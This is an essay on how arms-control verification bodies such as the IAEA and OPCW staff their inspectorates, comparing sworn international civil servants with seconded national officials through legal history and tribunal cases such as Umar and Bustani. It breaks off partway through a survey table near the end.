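# Sworn international staff and seconded national officials in verification bodies

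## Two ways to staff a verification body

A verification body is an organisation that checks whether the parties to an agreement comply with it. States that give up a weapon, or promise to use a dangerous technology only for peaceful ends, usually declare what they hold, such as the kilograms of enriched uranium at one plant or the tonnes of a chemical at another. The body's inspectors then visit the sites, count what is there, take samples, install cameras and seals, and compare what they find with the declarations. They report their findings to the member states, which decide what to do about them. Some of the staff are employees of the body and answer only to it, while others are national officials whom a government lends for a time.

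The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in Vienna, aims under Article II of its Statute to spread the peaceful use of atomic energy and to ensure, as far as it can, that its assistance is not used for military purposes. Its inspectors also check nuclear material in states that have promised, mostly under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, not to build nuclear weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, verifies the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which states destroy their chemical weapons and agree never to make more. Its inspectors monitored the destruction of the declared stockpiles and still visit chemical plants whose products could be used as weapons.

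### Why the parties must trust the inspectors

*The international civil service* (Tavadian, 2024), a doctoral thesis by a lawyer who is himself an international official, uses the prisoners' dilemma to explain why states need such organisations. A prosecutor questions two suspects separately. If both keep silent, each serves thirty days; if both confess, each serves a year; if only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves five years. Whatever the other does, each does better by confessing, so both confess and serve a year instead of thirty days. Two states that have agreed to disarm can face much the same problem. Each would rather see both disarm than both arm, but the worst outcome is to disarm alone. A go-between who can tell each side what the other is doing removes much of the reason to cheat, but only if the go-between is independent and impartial, a condition Tavadian treats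 as central.

That condition can greatly change how much a clean report reassures another state. Suppose state A thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that state B is cheating, and the inspectors then give B a clean report. If A believes these inspectors would pass an honest B 95 times in a hundred and a cheating B only 10 times, its estimate should fall to under 3 per cent. If A suspects that the inspectors are B's friends and would pass a cheating B 80 times in a hundred, the same report leaves the estimate at about 17 per cent, even if the inspectors did exactly the same work.

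Adverse findings are also weakened when the inspectors' real employers are rivals of the accused state, because its friends can attribute them to politics and governments that would rather not act have an excuse. Two parties can avoid this problem through mutual inspection, in which each sends its own national officials to check the other and believes what they report. That does little for a treaty with a hundred or more parties, because most have no inspectors to send and would have to trust the findings of those that do.

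Tavadian writes about international secretariats in general, and he likens their staff to mediators rather than judges. Inspectors are more like judges, because they establish facts that may count against a member state. If his argument holds for people who prepare meetings and broker compromises, it should apply even more strongly to inspectors.

### The two models compared

An international civil servant is an employee of an international organisation who may take instructions only from that organisation. A seconded official is on temporary loan to an international body from a national government or agency, where the official keeps a post or a right of return.

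Job titles do not reliably show whether someone is sworn international staff or a seconded national official. The UN's staff rules do not list UN Volunteers as staff, yet the UN's lawyers concluded in 1998 that they count as international civil servants. Tavadian derives a three-part test from that opinion and a later one: the person pledges loyalty to the organisation, its executive head appoints and instructs them, and their duties are exclusively international.

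A seconded official can formally meet all three. The UN General Assembly has decided that secondment from government service is consistent with the UN Charter, provided that the official serves only the organisation during the secondment. The models differ in the official's dependence on the home government, which can decline to extend the secondment and will often decide the official's next post. Tavadian notes that in NATO, Interpol (the international police organisation) and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, a seconding country can have its official's service ended by requesting it.

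The table gives the usual arrangements. Practice varies, most of all over pay.

| | International civil servant | Seconded official |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects them | The executive head, under rules that the member states set | The home government proposes or releases them; the body accepts them |
| Who pays them | The body | The body, the home government or both |
| Who instructs them | The executive head alone | The executive head during the loan, where they have sworn loyalty to the body; the home government may still make its wishes known |
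| Who disciplines them | The executive head, up to dismissal | The body during the loan; the home government can recall them and controls their career afterwards |
| Who next employs them | The body, if it renews the contract, or an employer they find for themselves | Usually the home government |
| Whose secrets they may see | Those that inspected states and other members entrust to the body | The same, and also those of the home government if they keep its security clearance (its permission to see its secrets) |

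Both kinds of staff must protect the confidential information of the states they inspect. Article VII of the IAEA Statute, as printed in English in East Germany's law gazette (Gesetzblatt der DDR (1974)), forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets or other confidential information, subject to their responsibilities to the Agency. A seconded official with a security clearance must also keep his own government's secrets, and may know something about a site that he cannot tell his fellow inspectors.

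### From the League of Nations to the UN Charter

Lending officials is the older practice. In *The International Civil Servant in Law and in Fact*, a lecture at Oxford, the UN's second Secretary-General, Hammarskjöld (1961), recalled that member countries had staffed the international bureaux before the First World War with temporary secondees. The earliest plan for the secretariat of the League of Nations, founded after that war, also relied on national officials. Sir Maurice Hankey, a senior British official, proposed nine national secretaries who would each have a national staff and take turns as secretary to the League's Council. Supporters of a secretariat made of national delegations wanted each government to pay its own delegation and hold it responsible, which would have left the Secretary-General to coordinate them.

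Sir Eric Drummond, the British civil servant whom the Treaty of Versailles named as the League's first Secretary-General, argued for a staff responsible to him alone. He reasoned that international conferences had suffered from poor preparation, and that an impartial staff could set out a problem objectively before the delegates met and mark the points on which governments already agreed. Governments could also trust staff who served all members to carry out decisions without national bias. Drummond could build on the joint supply committees, with permanent secretariats, that the Allies had run during the war, and a number of the people who staffed them moved to the League.

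Arthur Balfour, the British member of the Council, set out Drummond's principles in a May 1920 report, which the Council adopted. Once appointed, staff were to be "the servants only of the League of Nations", and Balfour proposed that they accept no decorations while in office except for earlier services. A year later the League's Assembly adopted the Noblemaire Report, which called for competitive selection and advised against recruiting mainly from national administrations. It warned that officials from that background might keep thinking of their prospects at home and so be tempted to back a national point of view, an argument that later made up much of the case against secondment.

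The governments of 1920 probably had no firm belief in an independent staff. Tavadian cites the recollection of William Rappard, a League official, that for the first three or four years member states took little interest in an organisation they thought insignificant. When they began to care, in the late 1920s, they pressed for posts, and seconded diplomats from Italy, Germany, Japan and Spain gradually replaced many of Drummond's original team. The League's founding treaty, the Covenant, did not guarantee independence and made staff appointments subject to the Council's approval. Under Drummond's successor, Joseph Avenol, some staff openly sided with their own governments, and in June 1940 Avenol expelled every British official. The League could easily keep its staff independent while little depended on them, but a verification body cannot count on such a quiet start, because its first serious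 finding may accuse a member.

The founders of the UN moved the rule from staff regulations into the organization's founding treaty, the Charter. Article 100, in the Charter's chapter on the Secretariat (*Chapter XV*), forbids the Secretary-General and the staff to seek or receive instructions from any government or other outside authority. It also commits every member state to respect the international character of their work and not to try to influence them. Article 101 gives the Secretary-General the power to appoint staff under regulations made by the General Assembly. It puts "efficiency, competence, and integrity" first in recruitment and asks for due regard to a wide geographical spread. Accounts of Article 100's origin differ. Hammarskjöld credits China, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, whereas Tavadian names Canada, New Zealand and Uruguay; both report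 that the vote was unanimous.

The commission that prepared the UN's first sessions in 1945 considered a proposal to require each government's consent before the UN hired one of its nationals. Most states rejected it because it would have given governments leverage over the Secretary-General. The commission also doubted that officials could fully put the international interest first if they were "merely detached temporarily from national administrations and dependent upon them for their future".

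The verification bodies adopted Drummond's model almost unchanged. In 1932 the League introduced a declaration in which officials promised to act only in its interests and to take no outside instructions. The IAEA's *Oath of Office*, which its Director General swears, repeats that promise nearly word for word, replacing the League with the Agency.

The older model did not disappear. The Soviet Union and its allies told their nationals at the UN to accept only fixed terms of two to five years. In 1974, according to the count Tavadian reports, only one of the 153 Soviet nationals in the Secretariat held a permanent contract. Hammarskjöld did not object to "a reasonable number" of seconded officials, who did valuable work on tasks that called for a diplomatic or technical background, but he expected serious strain if short-term officials made up more than about a third of the staff. He did not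 explain how he arrived at that figure, and he was speaking while the Soviet Union was attacking him over his handling of the Congo crisis, so it is best read as an experienced administrator's judgement. He added that the UN should, as far as possible, keep seconded officials away from assignments in which their status and nationality might embarrass them or the parties, which could exclude them from much of a verification body's work.

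### Independence, impartiality and competence

Debates about staffing often confuse independence, impartiality and competence. Independence is freedom from instructions. Tavadian treats it as a matter of relationships, in which no outsider should be able to punish an official for honest work or reward one for distorting it. Impartiality means treating the parties evenly and depends on the official's state of mind. Competence is the ability to do the job, which for an inspector may mean recognising what a pipe, a residue or a gap in a logbook implies.

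A chemist who resigned for good after twenty years in a defence laboratory and joined a verification body can be independent and competent without being impartial. No government can instruct her or offer her a post she wants, and she knows nerve agents as well as anyone. But she is not impartial if she left the laboratory convinced that one particular country cheats, and reads an ambiguous sample from that country as evidence of guilt and a similar sample from elsewhere as contamination. A colleague on loan from a ministry may judge both samples fairly and still lack independence, because the ministry can call him home.

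Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat, was an able UN official who lacked independence from his government. From 1973 to 1978 he was Under-Secretary-General for Political and Security Council Affairs, one of the UN's most senior posts. In his autobiography, written after he defected to the United States, he described using the office to place agents of the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, in UN jobs and pass information to Moscow. A defector's memoir calls for some caution, but Brian Urquhart, a long-serving British UN official, confirmed in his own memoirs that Shevchenko relayed material to the Soviet delegation.

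Some governments have doubted that impartiality is possible. Hammarskjöld opened his lecture with a remark attributed to the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, that "while there are neutral countries, there are no neutral men". He gave his plainest reply at a press conference two weeks later, where he said that everyone has convictions but a person of integrity can still act neutrally. This distinction is useful to a verification body because other people can check an official's conduct but not their convictions. A second inspector can repeat a measurement, and a laboratory can analyse a sample without knowing which country it came from. These precautions reduce the effect of bias, but they do not stop an official from secretly passing the results to a ministry. To address that risk, the body needs rules about who pays, promotes and recalls its staff.

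### Where the expertise sits

A verification body often cannot recruit for all three qualities at once. Someone who can recognise a disguised enrichment plant, or tell a pesticide production line from a nerve-agent one, may well have learned to do so in a national weapons programme or an intelligence agency. Governments also own much of the secret information that inspectors use to decide where to look. As a result, the people best able to make a finding often have backgrounds that give other states a reason to doubt it.

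This problem was acute for the UN inspectors who searched Iraq for forbidden weapons in the 1990s, because governments supplied many of the experts and much of the intelligence. An agreement on artificial intelligence would raise it again, because much of the public-sector expertise in testing advanced models is in national AI institutes, which are government bodies.

An international body may rely on governments even to vet its recruits. Hammarskjöld pointed out that the UN could not have an investigating agency like those of its members, so it had to accept members' help in checking applicants, although the final decision stayed with the Secretary-General.

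A verification body could reduce this dependence by training its own specialists. That is reasonable for much routine work, such as measuring declared material or auditing records, but it works less well for the most sensitive skills. If a nuclear agency taught weapon design to staff from dozens of countries, many of whom will later return home, it would spread the knowledge that its inspections are meant to contain.

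## What the oath of independence does and what protects it

A verification body has to recruit many of its experts from people who have worked for governments, so on appointment it asks each of them to promise independence. This declaration of office would have little force by itself, so the treaties support it with a matching promise from the member states and immunity for staff from national courts. Staff can also challenge a dismissal before an international tribunal.

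### What each side promises

The Director General of the IAEA swears to exercise his functions "in all loyalty, discretion and conscience", and then repeats the old League of Nations promise to serve only the organisation. He may neither seek nor accept outside instructions, so an official who asks his ministry for guidance breaks the oath even if the ministry declines to give any. The oath covers only his work for the Agency, and he keeps his nationality and whatever ties he has at home.

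OPCW staff swear an oath that opens in almost the same words. UN staff make the same promises in their declaration of office and also promise to respect the staff rules. Under the OPCW's *Staff Regulations and Interim Staff Rules*, loyalty to the organisation always takes precedence over a staff member's "other interests or ties". The International Civil Service Commission, an expert body that oversees conditions of service across the UN system, spells out these duties in its standards of conduct, under which no international civil servant, including anyone on secondment, represents a government.

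Inspectors must also not share what they learn with their own governments. The Chemical Weapons Convention's Confidentiality Annex (published online by the Federation of American Scientists) forbids staff to pass information about an inspected state to any other state, or to disclose confidential information even after they leave. Each staff member also signs a secrecy agreement, but the OPCW's *Technical Secretariat (Article VIII(D))* (2015), a chapter of its collected legal texts, says this agreement lasts only five years after employment ends. After that, former inspectors are still bound by the treaty's general ban on disclosure.

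Member states, for their part, promise in the founding treaties to respect the staff's independence. The table compares the IAEA Statute, Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention and the UN texts.

| | IAEA Statute, Article VII | Chemical Weapons Convention, Article VIII | UN Charter and declaration of office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose instructions staff must refuse | Any source outside the Agency | Any government or other source outside the organisation | Any government or other source outside the UN |
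| To whom staff answer | The Director General, who works under the Board of Governors | Only the Conference (all the members) and the Executive Council (41 of them) | Only the UN |
| What members promise | To respect the international character of the staff's responsibilities and not to seek to influence them | The same, with express mention of inspectors | The same |
| What counts in recruitment, after merit | Members' contributions to the Agency; a wide geographical spread | A wide geographical spread; only citizens of member states may serve | A wide geographical spread |

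Under all of these texts, governments can still direct the staff, but only by acting together through the governing bodies. An inspector may therefore have to carry out a policy that his own government voted against. He must also ignore a private request from any government, including one that voted for the policy.

### Who can punish a breach

An official who breaks the oath can lose their job. The OPCW has a Joint Disciplinary Committee for such cases, and its rules allow summary dismissal for serious misconduct.

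A government that pressures staff risks much less than a staff member who breaks the oath. The IAEA Statute allows the General Conference to suspend a member that has persistently violated the Statute, but only by a two-thirds majority and on the recommendation of the Board of Governors. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, no state can be deprived of its membership. Neither treaty's article on staff sets a penalty for pressuring an inspector. Judges have mostly dealt with such pressure indirectly, by ruling against organisations that gave in to it.

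### Immunity and the staff tribunal

Functional immunity means that national courts cannot try officials for what they do in their official capacity. Without it, a government that disliked a finding could prosecute the inspector who made it. The IAEA Statute gives staff the immunities they need for "the independent exercise of their functions", and the Chemical Weapons Convention uses the same phrase. The Convention's Verification Annex gives OPCW staff a separate set of immunities during inspections.

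The immunity exists for the organisation's benefit, so an official cannot use it as a personal privilege. Earlier OPCW staff regulations state that it does not excuse staff from private debts or from obeying the law. When a question of immunity arises, the staff member must report it at once, and the Director-General decides whether to waive the immunity, after consulting the Executive Council where appropriate. Tavadian cites an American case about a manager at the International Finance Corporation, part of the World Bank, whom a colleague accused of sexual harassment and assault. The court refused him immunity because such acts were not part of his functions.

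Officials in the field also need the state they are visiting to recognise their immunity. In June 2012 the International Criminal Court sent staff to Libya to see Saif al-Islam Gaddafi, the captured son of the country's former ruler. Local authorities detained the staff shortly after the meeting and held them for almost a month on charges that included spying. According to Tavadian, a later review found that the Court's Registrar had sent them without first agreeing their immunities with Libya. A tribunal held the Court responsible in 2018. Inspectors could easily face the same accusation, since their job is to collect information that a state may want to hide.

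Organisations usually have immunity from national courts too, so a dismissed inspector cannot sue his employer there. Without this immunity, Austrian courts could decide who kept a job at the IAEA, which would give Austria a power over the staff that no other member had. But staff still need a remedy somewhere. The European Court of Human Rights held in Waite and Kennedy, a case about the European Space Agency's immunity in Germany, that a material factor was whether the people suing had "reasonable alternative means" of protecting their rights.

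Staff of the IAEA and the OPCW can instead complain to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's agency for labour standards. The tribunal hears complaints from the staff of any organisation that has accepted its jurisdiction and met its conditions. It can set aside an organisation's decision and award damages.

### A government veto over an appointment

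The IAEA once advertised a post for which every candidate needed his government's endorsement. Umar, a Pakistani who already worked for the Agency, applied but could not get Pakistan's support, and the Agency rejected him. In 1998, Tavadian reports, the ILO's tribunal held in Umar v. IAEA (Judgment No. 1733) that the Agency had no power to set such a condition. The tribunal reasoned that a Director General who lets a member state veto an appointment is "receiving instructions" from outside and failing to put the quality of the candidate first.

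The ruling gave "instructions" a broad meaning. A government that withholds its endorsement has not ordered anyone to do anything, but under the Agency's rule, withholding it was enough to decide the outcome. The 1945 preparatory commission foresaw this danger when it refused to make UN appointments depend on government consent. States can still refuse a named inspector access to their sites, but that right gives them no say over whether the body employs him.

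In 2014 the tribunal applied similar reasoning to an official whom the IAEA had moved off its work with Iran after Iranian officials complained about his conduct. It said the Agency should first have investigated the complaints and established that they were true. It added that the transfer could look like a response to Iranian pressure, when the Agency must "be, and be seen as, independent". This matters for verification because an inspected state has a motive to complain about the inspectors who find the most.

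Executive heads may still ask governments for their views. In a 1980 case that Tavadian describes, an organisation planned to renew a Romanian official's contract for five years but dropped the plan when Romania objected. The tribunal accepted that the head could consult Romania and follow its advice if the reasons were sound. But Romania had given no cogent reason, and wanting to please a member state was not enough. A government that gives a plausible reason, such as a security concern, would presumably have a better chance of getting its way.

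### The removal of José Bustani

Umar's case concerned one state's hold over one post. The ILO Administrative Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232* (2003), Bustani v. OPCW, dealt with a harder problem, because the organisation's members had acted together through its highest body.

The OPCW's Conference appointed José Bustani, a Brazilian, as Director-General in 1997. In May 2000 it renewed his appointment by acclamation for a second term that was to end on 12 May 2005. On 28 February 2002 the American representative criticised his management and asked him to resign. The United States, a major contributor to the budget, then put a no-confidence motion to the Executive Council. The motion failed, with 17 members in favour, 5 against and 18 abstaining. The United States then called for a special session of the Conference. It accused Bustani of, among other things, managing finances poorly, lacking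 transparency and destroying staff morale, and he answered the charges. On 22 April the Conference removed him with immediate effect by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions.

The two bodies reached different results partly because they count votes differently. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Executive Council needs two-thirds of all its 41 members, or 28 votes, to decide a matter of substance. The Conference needs only two-thirds of the members present and voting. The 48 states that voted to remove Bustani were just under half of those present, but they cast 87 per cent of the votes for or against. The motion that failed in the Council would have passed under the Conference's rule.

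Bustani took his case to the ILO Administrative Tribunal. The OPCW argued that the tribunal could not hear it because a Director-General was not a "staff member" and his removal was a political decision rather than an administrative one. The tribunal rejected both points. It reasoned that Paragraph 46 of Article VIII, which bans outside instructions, covers the Director-General as well as the inspectors and other staff, so he too was an international civil servant. It also held that ending his contract early was an administrative decision "even if it is based on political considerations". The OPCW further objected that he had skipped its internal Appeals Council, but the judges found it hard to imagine him appealing to a council set up under his own authority, with his successor making the final decision.

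On the substance, the tribunal called the Conference's stated reasons "extremely vague". It described the independence of international civil servants as an "essential guarantee" for them and for the proper working of their organisations. A fixed term protects the independence of an organisation's head only if the members cannot end it at will. The judges left open dismissal for grave misconduct, but only after a fair procedure in which the accused could defend himself before an independent and impartial body. Bustani had also claimed that the United States threatened to withhold its contributions if he stayed. The tribunal found that the Conference had "felt bound" to act at American insistence, but it did not need to rule on whether this was a misuse of authority because it had already found the dismissal unlawful.

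The OPCW's side of the case has some merit. *The Bustani Case Before the ILOAT*, a casenote on the judgment, points out that the head of an international organisation is not only an employee, and that lawyers disagree over how far judges may review the decisions of political bodies. A Director-General has to negotiate with governments, and one whom many distrust may struggle to get inspections done. Under the tribunal's reasoning, member states that think their head is honest but ineffective must usually wait for the term to end. The OPCW's argument would be much weaker if member states had removed an ordinary inspector, who has no such political role.

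Bustani won, but the victory changed little at the OPCW. The tribunal set aside the decision to remove him and awarded him his pay up to May 2005, less what he had received on leaving. It also awarded 5,000 euros in costs and 50,000 euros for moral injury. He had claimed a million for moral injury, to be spent on the OPCW's technical assistance to developing countries. He did not ask for his job back. The judgment came fifteen months after the vote, and by his account the organisation had found his replacement within two months. The OPCW's members fund it jointly, so the states that had voted to keep him shared the bill, and the government that had pressed for his removal paid no separate penalty.

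### Does an oath change anything?

Sceptics can reasonably object that taking an oath does not change anyone's loyalty to their country. This objection would be close to decisive if the oath were meant to change people's feelings.

The usual reply is that the oath changes who may give an official orders and who may dismiss him. Events at the UN in the early 1950s show how far this protects officials. American investigators were looking for communists among US citizens on the staff, and some staff invoked their constitutional right not to answer a federal grand jury's questions. The US government could not dismiss them itself, so it asked the Secretary-General, Trygve Lie, to do it. He gave way and, by Tavadian's account, dismissed twenty people. The UN's staff tribunal ruled for dismissed staff and awarded compensation, as did the ILO's tribunal in similar cases from UNESCO. Some member states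 refused to provide the money, but in 1954 the International Court of Justice advised that the General Assembly had no right to withhold it.

The law therefore gave the staff compensation but did not keep them in their jobs, because Lie had not resisted. One of his successors did resist when Burundi repeatedly asked the UN in 1981 and 1982 not to extend the contract of Manirakiza, a Burundian who was deputy head of the UN's Economic Commission for Africa. Burundi first claimed to need him at home, then complained that he had written a political paper against the government. The Secretary-General examined the paper, decided that it showed poor judgement but was not misconduct, and refused to dismiss him. If Manirakiza had been on loan from a ministry, Burundi could have recalled him.

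The protection staff rules give is weakest where a government has power over the person as well as the job. In the 1980s East Germany arrested one of its own nationals, a UNESCO official, while he was visiting East Berlin on official business. A military court tried him in secret and sentenced him to three years in prison. Afterwards the authorities would not let him leave the country, and he sent UNESCO a letter asking for early retirement and telling it to pay his pension to the East German foreign ministry. UNESCO agreed, although its head realised that he had probably signed under duress. In 1993 the ILO's tribunal ruled that UNESCO should have refused, but no staff rule could have freed him from prison.

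### Money, posts and sympathy

A government that pays a large part of a body's budget can influence it without instructing anyone, because staff whose jobs depend on that money have reason not to annoy the government. The IAEA and the OPCW both take away a member's vote when its arrears reach two full years of contributions, unless the delay is beyond its control, so a large contributor can withhold a great deal of money before it automatically loses anything. In April 2026 the ILO, whose tribunal had decided both Umar's and Bustani's cases, appointed Sheng Li, a US Labor Department official, as its deputy head. According to News Times' *International Labour Organization appoints US official as deputy head after months-long delay* (2026), the United States traditionally holds that post as the biggest donor, with 22 per cent of the budget. At the time, it owed the ILO 257 million Swiss francs,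 and the organisation faced 295 job cuts because of these arrears.

Governments have long campaigned for posts for their nationals. In the UN's early years, the major powers and regional groups nominated eight Assistant Secretaries-General and expected them to present their nominators' views, until Hammarskjöld reorganised the top of the Secretariat in 1953. In 1997 the General Assembly declared that no state should have a monopoly on senior posts. According to Tavadian, the top jobs at the UN's children's fund and its food programme are still reserved for Americans. Large contributors to the IAEA can also cite its Statute, which allows recruiters to give "due regard" to members' contributions. The Chemical Weapons Convention has no such clause. Ambassadors can still lobby for candidates, because the ruling in Umar's case only stops governments from blocking them.

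An official who owes his post to that kind of lobbying may feel that he owes something in return. Tavadian supports this worry by citing the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who argues that people in every society feel obliged to repay favours. Cialdini's claim is about people in general, not inspectors in particular, but the UN's staff rules are based on the same assumption. They forbid staff to accept any gift, favour or decoration from a government, and help in winning a promotion may be worth far more to an official than a decoration.

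Sympathy is even harder to regulate. The International Civil Service Commission's standards limit what staff may say in public on controversial matters, but not what they privately believe. An inspector who hopes that a friendly country is innocent can give it the benefit of every doubt without speaking to anyone. He breaks his promise to act only in the body's interest, but a tribunal would have no government demand to examine. He can also guess from the news what his own government wants him to find, and he has a reason to act on the guess if he expects to work for it again when his contract ends.

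## How secondment works and where loyalty can divide

An official on secondment usually knows from the first day that he will work for his government again. How much influence that gives the government depends largely on the terms of the secondment.

The IAEA's cost-free experts are a useful example because the Agency publishes their terms. A cost-free expert is a specialist who works at an international body with funding from a donor government. The IAEA uses them when its own staff lack a skill or its regular budget cannot pay for it. Type A experts are sworn staff, while types B and C work under special service agreements, which are contracts with their own conditions. The published terms do not cover experts' jobs at home, but strictly, cost-free experts are on secondment only if they keep a post at home or have a right to return to one.

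### From nomination to return

For a type A post, the Agency first writes to governments that might pay, enclosing a job description and a cost estimate. An interested government runs its own application process and proposes at least three candidates, according to the IAEA's *Cost-Free Experts* (2019), a leaflet for member states. The Agency checks their qualifications and interviews those who meet its requirements. The donor then sends a formal pledge and the money, and the Agency makes an offer only after the money arrives. Sometimes a government starts the process by offering to fund an expert, and the Agency first decides whether it needs one.

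The government therefore draws up the shortlist, and the Agency chooses from it. *Cost-free experts*, an IAEA web page for applicants, advises people who want such a post to ask their foreign ministry where to apply. In Umar's case, the ILO's tribunal ruled that the Agency could not make an advertised post depend on a government's endorsement, but every cost-free expert needs one. The Agency could presumably answer that these posts would not exist without the donor's money.

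| | Type A | Type B | Type C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays the expert | The IAEA, with the donor's money | The donor | The donor and the IAEA share the cost |
| Contract | Staff appointment by the Director General | Special service agreement | Special service agreement |
| First term | One to two years | Up to two years | Up to two years |
| Longest service | Seven years, counting any other IAEA service | Three years | Three years |

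Type C is for experts from developing countries whose currency is not convertible. An expert who needs confidential safeguards information must be type A, so the experts closest to the inspectors' findings are sworn staff. They cannot manage or supervise staff, represent the Agency, make policy or take decisions. These restrictions reduce the harm a disloyal expert could do but do not eliminate it, because a manager who cannot interpret a radiation measurement has to rely on the specialist who can.

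A type A appointment can be extended only if the department still needs the expert, his work is satisfactory, and the donor agrees. A donor can therefore end an expert's service by declining to renew, even if the Agency values his work. If each extension lasted one or two years, like the first term, an expert who stayed the full seven years would need the donor's agreement three to six times.

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, sets clearer terms for a seconded official's job at home. It has had more than a thousand "seconded national experts" at a time, mostly on loan from national administrations. Their home employers keep paying their salaries, the Commission adds allowances, and both sides expect them to return when the loan ends. During the loan, they must serve only the Commission's interests and take no instructions from home.

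### Why bodies borrow staff

The strongest reason to borrow staff is that some skills hardly exist outside national institutions. *Meet the People of IAEA Safeguards*, from the International Safeguards Project Office, profiles Alexis Trahan, a cost-free expert who previously led safeguards projects at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Trahan now works with designers of advanced reactors so that they consider inspection needs before construction. The Office recruits for the Agency and has good reason to choose a success story, but the need is real, because few people know both how to build radiation detectors and how a state's whole nuclear programme fits together. A laboratory that employs such a person may be willing to lend them even if it would not let them leave permanently.

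Secondment can also bring in staff quickly. The war crimes tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda, which the UN Security Council set up in the 1990s, were slow to fill their posts. According to the United Nations' *Summary record of the 50th meeting* (1997), the Netherlands, speaking for the European Union, told other UN members in 1997 that the prosecutors could not have achieved their results without investigators and lawyers on loan. A body that must start inspections within weeks of a treaty or ceasefire could face the same delays in hiring.

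Seconded officials also know how their own governments think. A Dutch official at the Commission described colleagues asking him whether a draft proposal would be well received in the Netherlands, which saved time. In a verification body that habit would be dangerous, because an inspector who tells his colleagues how his government would react to a finding gives them a reason to change it.

### The UN's dispute over gratis personnel

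In the 1990s governments lent the UN Secretariat so many people, known as gratis personnel, that other members objected. Interns and technical cooperation experts, whom the UN classed as type I, caused little argument. The dispute was about type II, which included military officers, lawyers and investigators, many of whom did work that UN staff would normally do. At the end of October 1996 there were 442 type II personnel, including 141 in the peacekeeping department, 87 at the two tribunals, 64 in the humanitarian department and 112 at UNSCOM, the commission set up to disarm Iraq.

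In March 1997 Tanzania spoke for China and the Group of 77, then a bloc of 132 developing countries. It complained that some countries could not afford to lend staff. Only one of 63 gratis posts at the tribunals had gone to a national of a Group of 77 member. In the peacekeeping department the group's members filled 32 of 125 posts, although they had sent thousands of troops to UN operations. Tanzania also said that some gratis personnel ran Secretariat units without being clearly accountable to the Secretary-General, and that some of the countries pressing hardest for UN budget cuts were content to see lent staff fill the gaps. It took care not to question the integrity of the people on loan or the motives of the governments that had sent them.

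Earlier in the same meeting, the European Union had argued that the General Assembly itself had encouraged some of these loans. It wanted clearer rules but opposed a limit on the share of lent staff in any one unit, pointing out that UNSCOM and some other units relied heavily on outside funding to pay their staff. At a later meeting, according to United Nations minutes, Japan too was concerned about the loans' effect on the organisation's international character.

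The Assembly largely sided with the critics. In resolution 51/243 of 15 September 1997, it decided that the UN should not seek gratis personnel for financial reasons or use them to fill posts authorised for staff. The Secretary-General could accept new type II personnel only to do very specialised work for a limited time if the UN lacked the expertise, or to give urgent help with a new or expanded task until the Assembly had decided on the task's budget. He had to phase out the rest quickly.

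The United Nations' *Phasing out the use of gratis personnel in the Secretariat* (1997) reports that the number had fallen to 204 by 1 November 1997, including 130 in peacekeeping. Some of the fall came from changes in how staff were counted, since the Secretary-General was moving technical experts in humanitarian relief into type I and the new list had no entry for UNSCOM. He warned that a sudden mass withdrawal would seriously endanger the peacekeeping department's work, and proposed finishing the phase-out by the end of 1999. The Group of 77 wanted to move faster, and the Assembly's budget committee settled on February 1999 for replacing the lent staff. The Group of 77's *G-77 seeks to phase out "gratis personnel" as soon as possible* reports one delegate's complaint that the Secretariat still gave "different figures at different times".

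The resolution covers the UN Secretariat but not the IAEA, which still accepts cost-free experts for work its regular budget cannot finance. Even if every expert is honest, the countries that can pay for them decide which of this work gets done and who does it. A poorer member that already doubts the inspectors' impartiality may find that hard to accept.

### When a seconded official breaks with his government

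Resigning from his government does not make a seconded official an ordinary international civil servant. Vladimir Yakimetz, a Soviet national, joined the UN in 1977 on a five-year contract to revise Russian translations, and later moved to programme planning. In 1982 the UN extended his contract by a year, to 26 December 1983, and his letter of appointment stated that he was on secondment from the Soviet government. His head of department planned to ask for a further extension, but Yakimetz learned that the Soviet government was considering replacing him. In February 1983 he applied for asylum in the United States, resigned from his Soviet posts and told the UN that he intended to become an American resident.

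The UN refused to keep Yakimetz after he had served for more than five years. The General Assembly had promised fixed-term staff "every reasonable consideration" for a career post after five years of good service. Yakimetz argued that the UN had never really considered him because it thought it needed Soviet consent. He had some evidence for this, as the *New York Times* quoted the Secretary-General's executive assistant as saying that an extension required Soviet consent and that the Soviets had refused it.

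The UN Administrative Tribunal ruled against a seconded official in 1984. It treated a secondment as an agreement between the official, the government and the UN, which the official could not change alone. Renewing it required the government's consent. The UN could legally have given him a new career appointment, but the tribunal accepted the Secretary-General's word that he had considered doing so.

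Yakimetz then obtained a review by the International Court of Justice, which considered only whether the tribunal had failed to use its powers or had misread the UN Charter. In *Application for Review of Judgement No. 333* (1987), the Court found unanimously that the tribunal had not failed to use its powers, and by eleven votes to three that it had not misread the Charter. Yakimetz had argued that the Charter puts merit first. The Court replied that a "paramount" consideration is not the only one, and that the Secretary-General could also weigh the interests of the organisation. The Secretary-General could have kept Yakimetz despite the Soviet objection, but was not obliged to.

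An official in this position thus depends on how willing the executive head is to resist the official's former government. The official has some legal protection, because the IAEA lost the Romanian official's case in 1980 after letting Romania's wishes prevail without a good reason. But the Yakimetz ruling leaves an executive head wide discretion to give in to that government, as long as he can say he considered the matter properly.

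During the Cold War, Soviet and East European citizens could join the UN Secretariat only on secondment, and their governments also made them hand over a large part of their UN salaries. Some Western governments topped up their nationals' pay, which made UN jobs easier to fill. Both practices weaken independence, because a deduction leaves an official with less to lose if the UN dismisses him, and his government can stop a top-up.

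### What surveys of seconded officials have found

The best measurements come from the European Commission, where Jarle Trondal, a Norwegian political scientist, and several colleagues have surveyed seconded national experts. These experts seem to be a hard test of independence because their home employers pay them and expect them back. However, in 2007 there were only 1,132 of them alongside 11,263 permanent administrators, and no secondee headed a unit.

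*The Compound Machinery of Government*, by Trondal, van den Berg and Suvarierol, combined three surveys with 169 replies in total. One covered current seconded experts, mostly Swedish and Norwegian, in 2004; the others covered current and former Dutch experts. Respondents said whether seconded experts act as independent experts or as representatives of member states, and to whom they themselves felt loyal in their current jobs. The table counts "very strong" and "fairly strong" loyalty together.

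| | Nordic, current (72 replies) | Dutch, current (46) | Dutch, former (51) |
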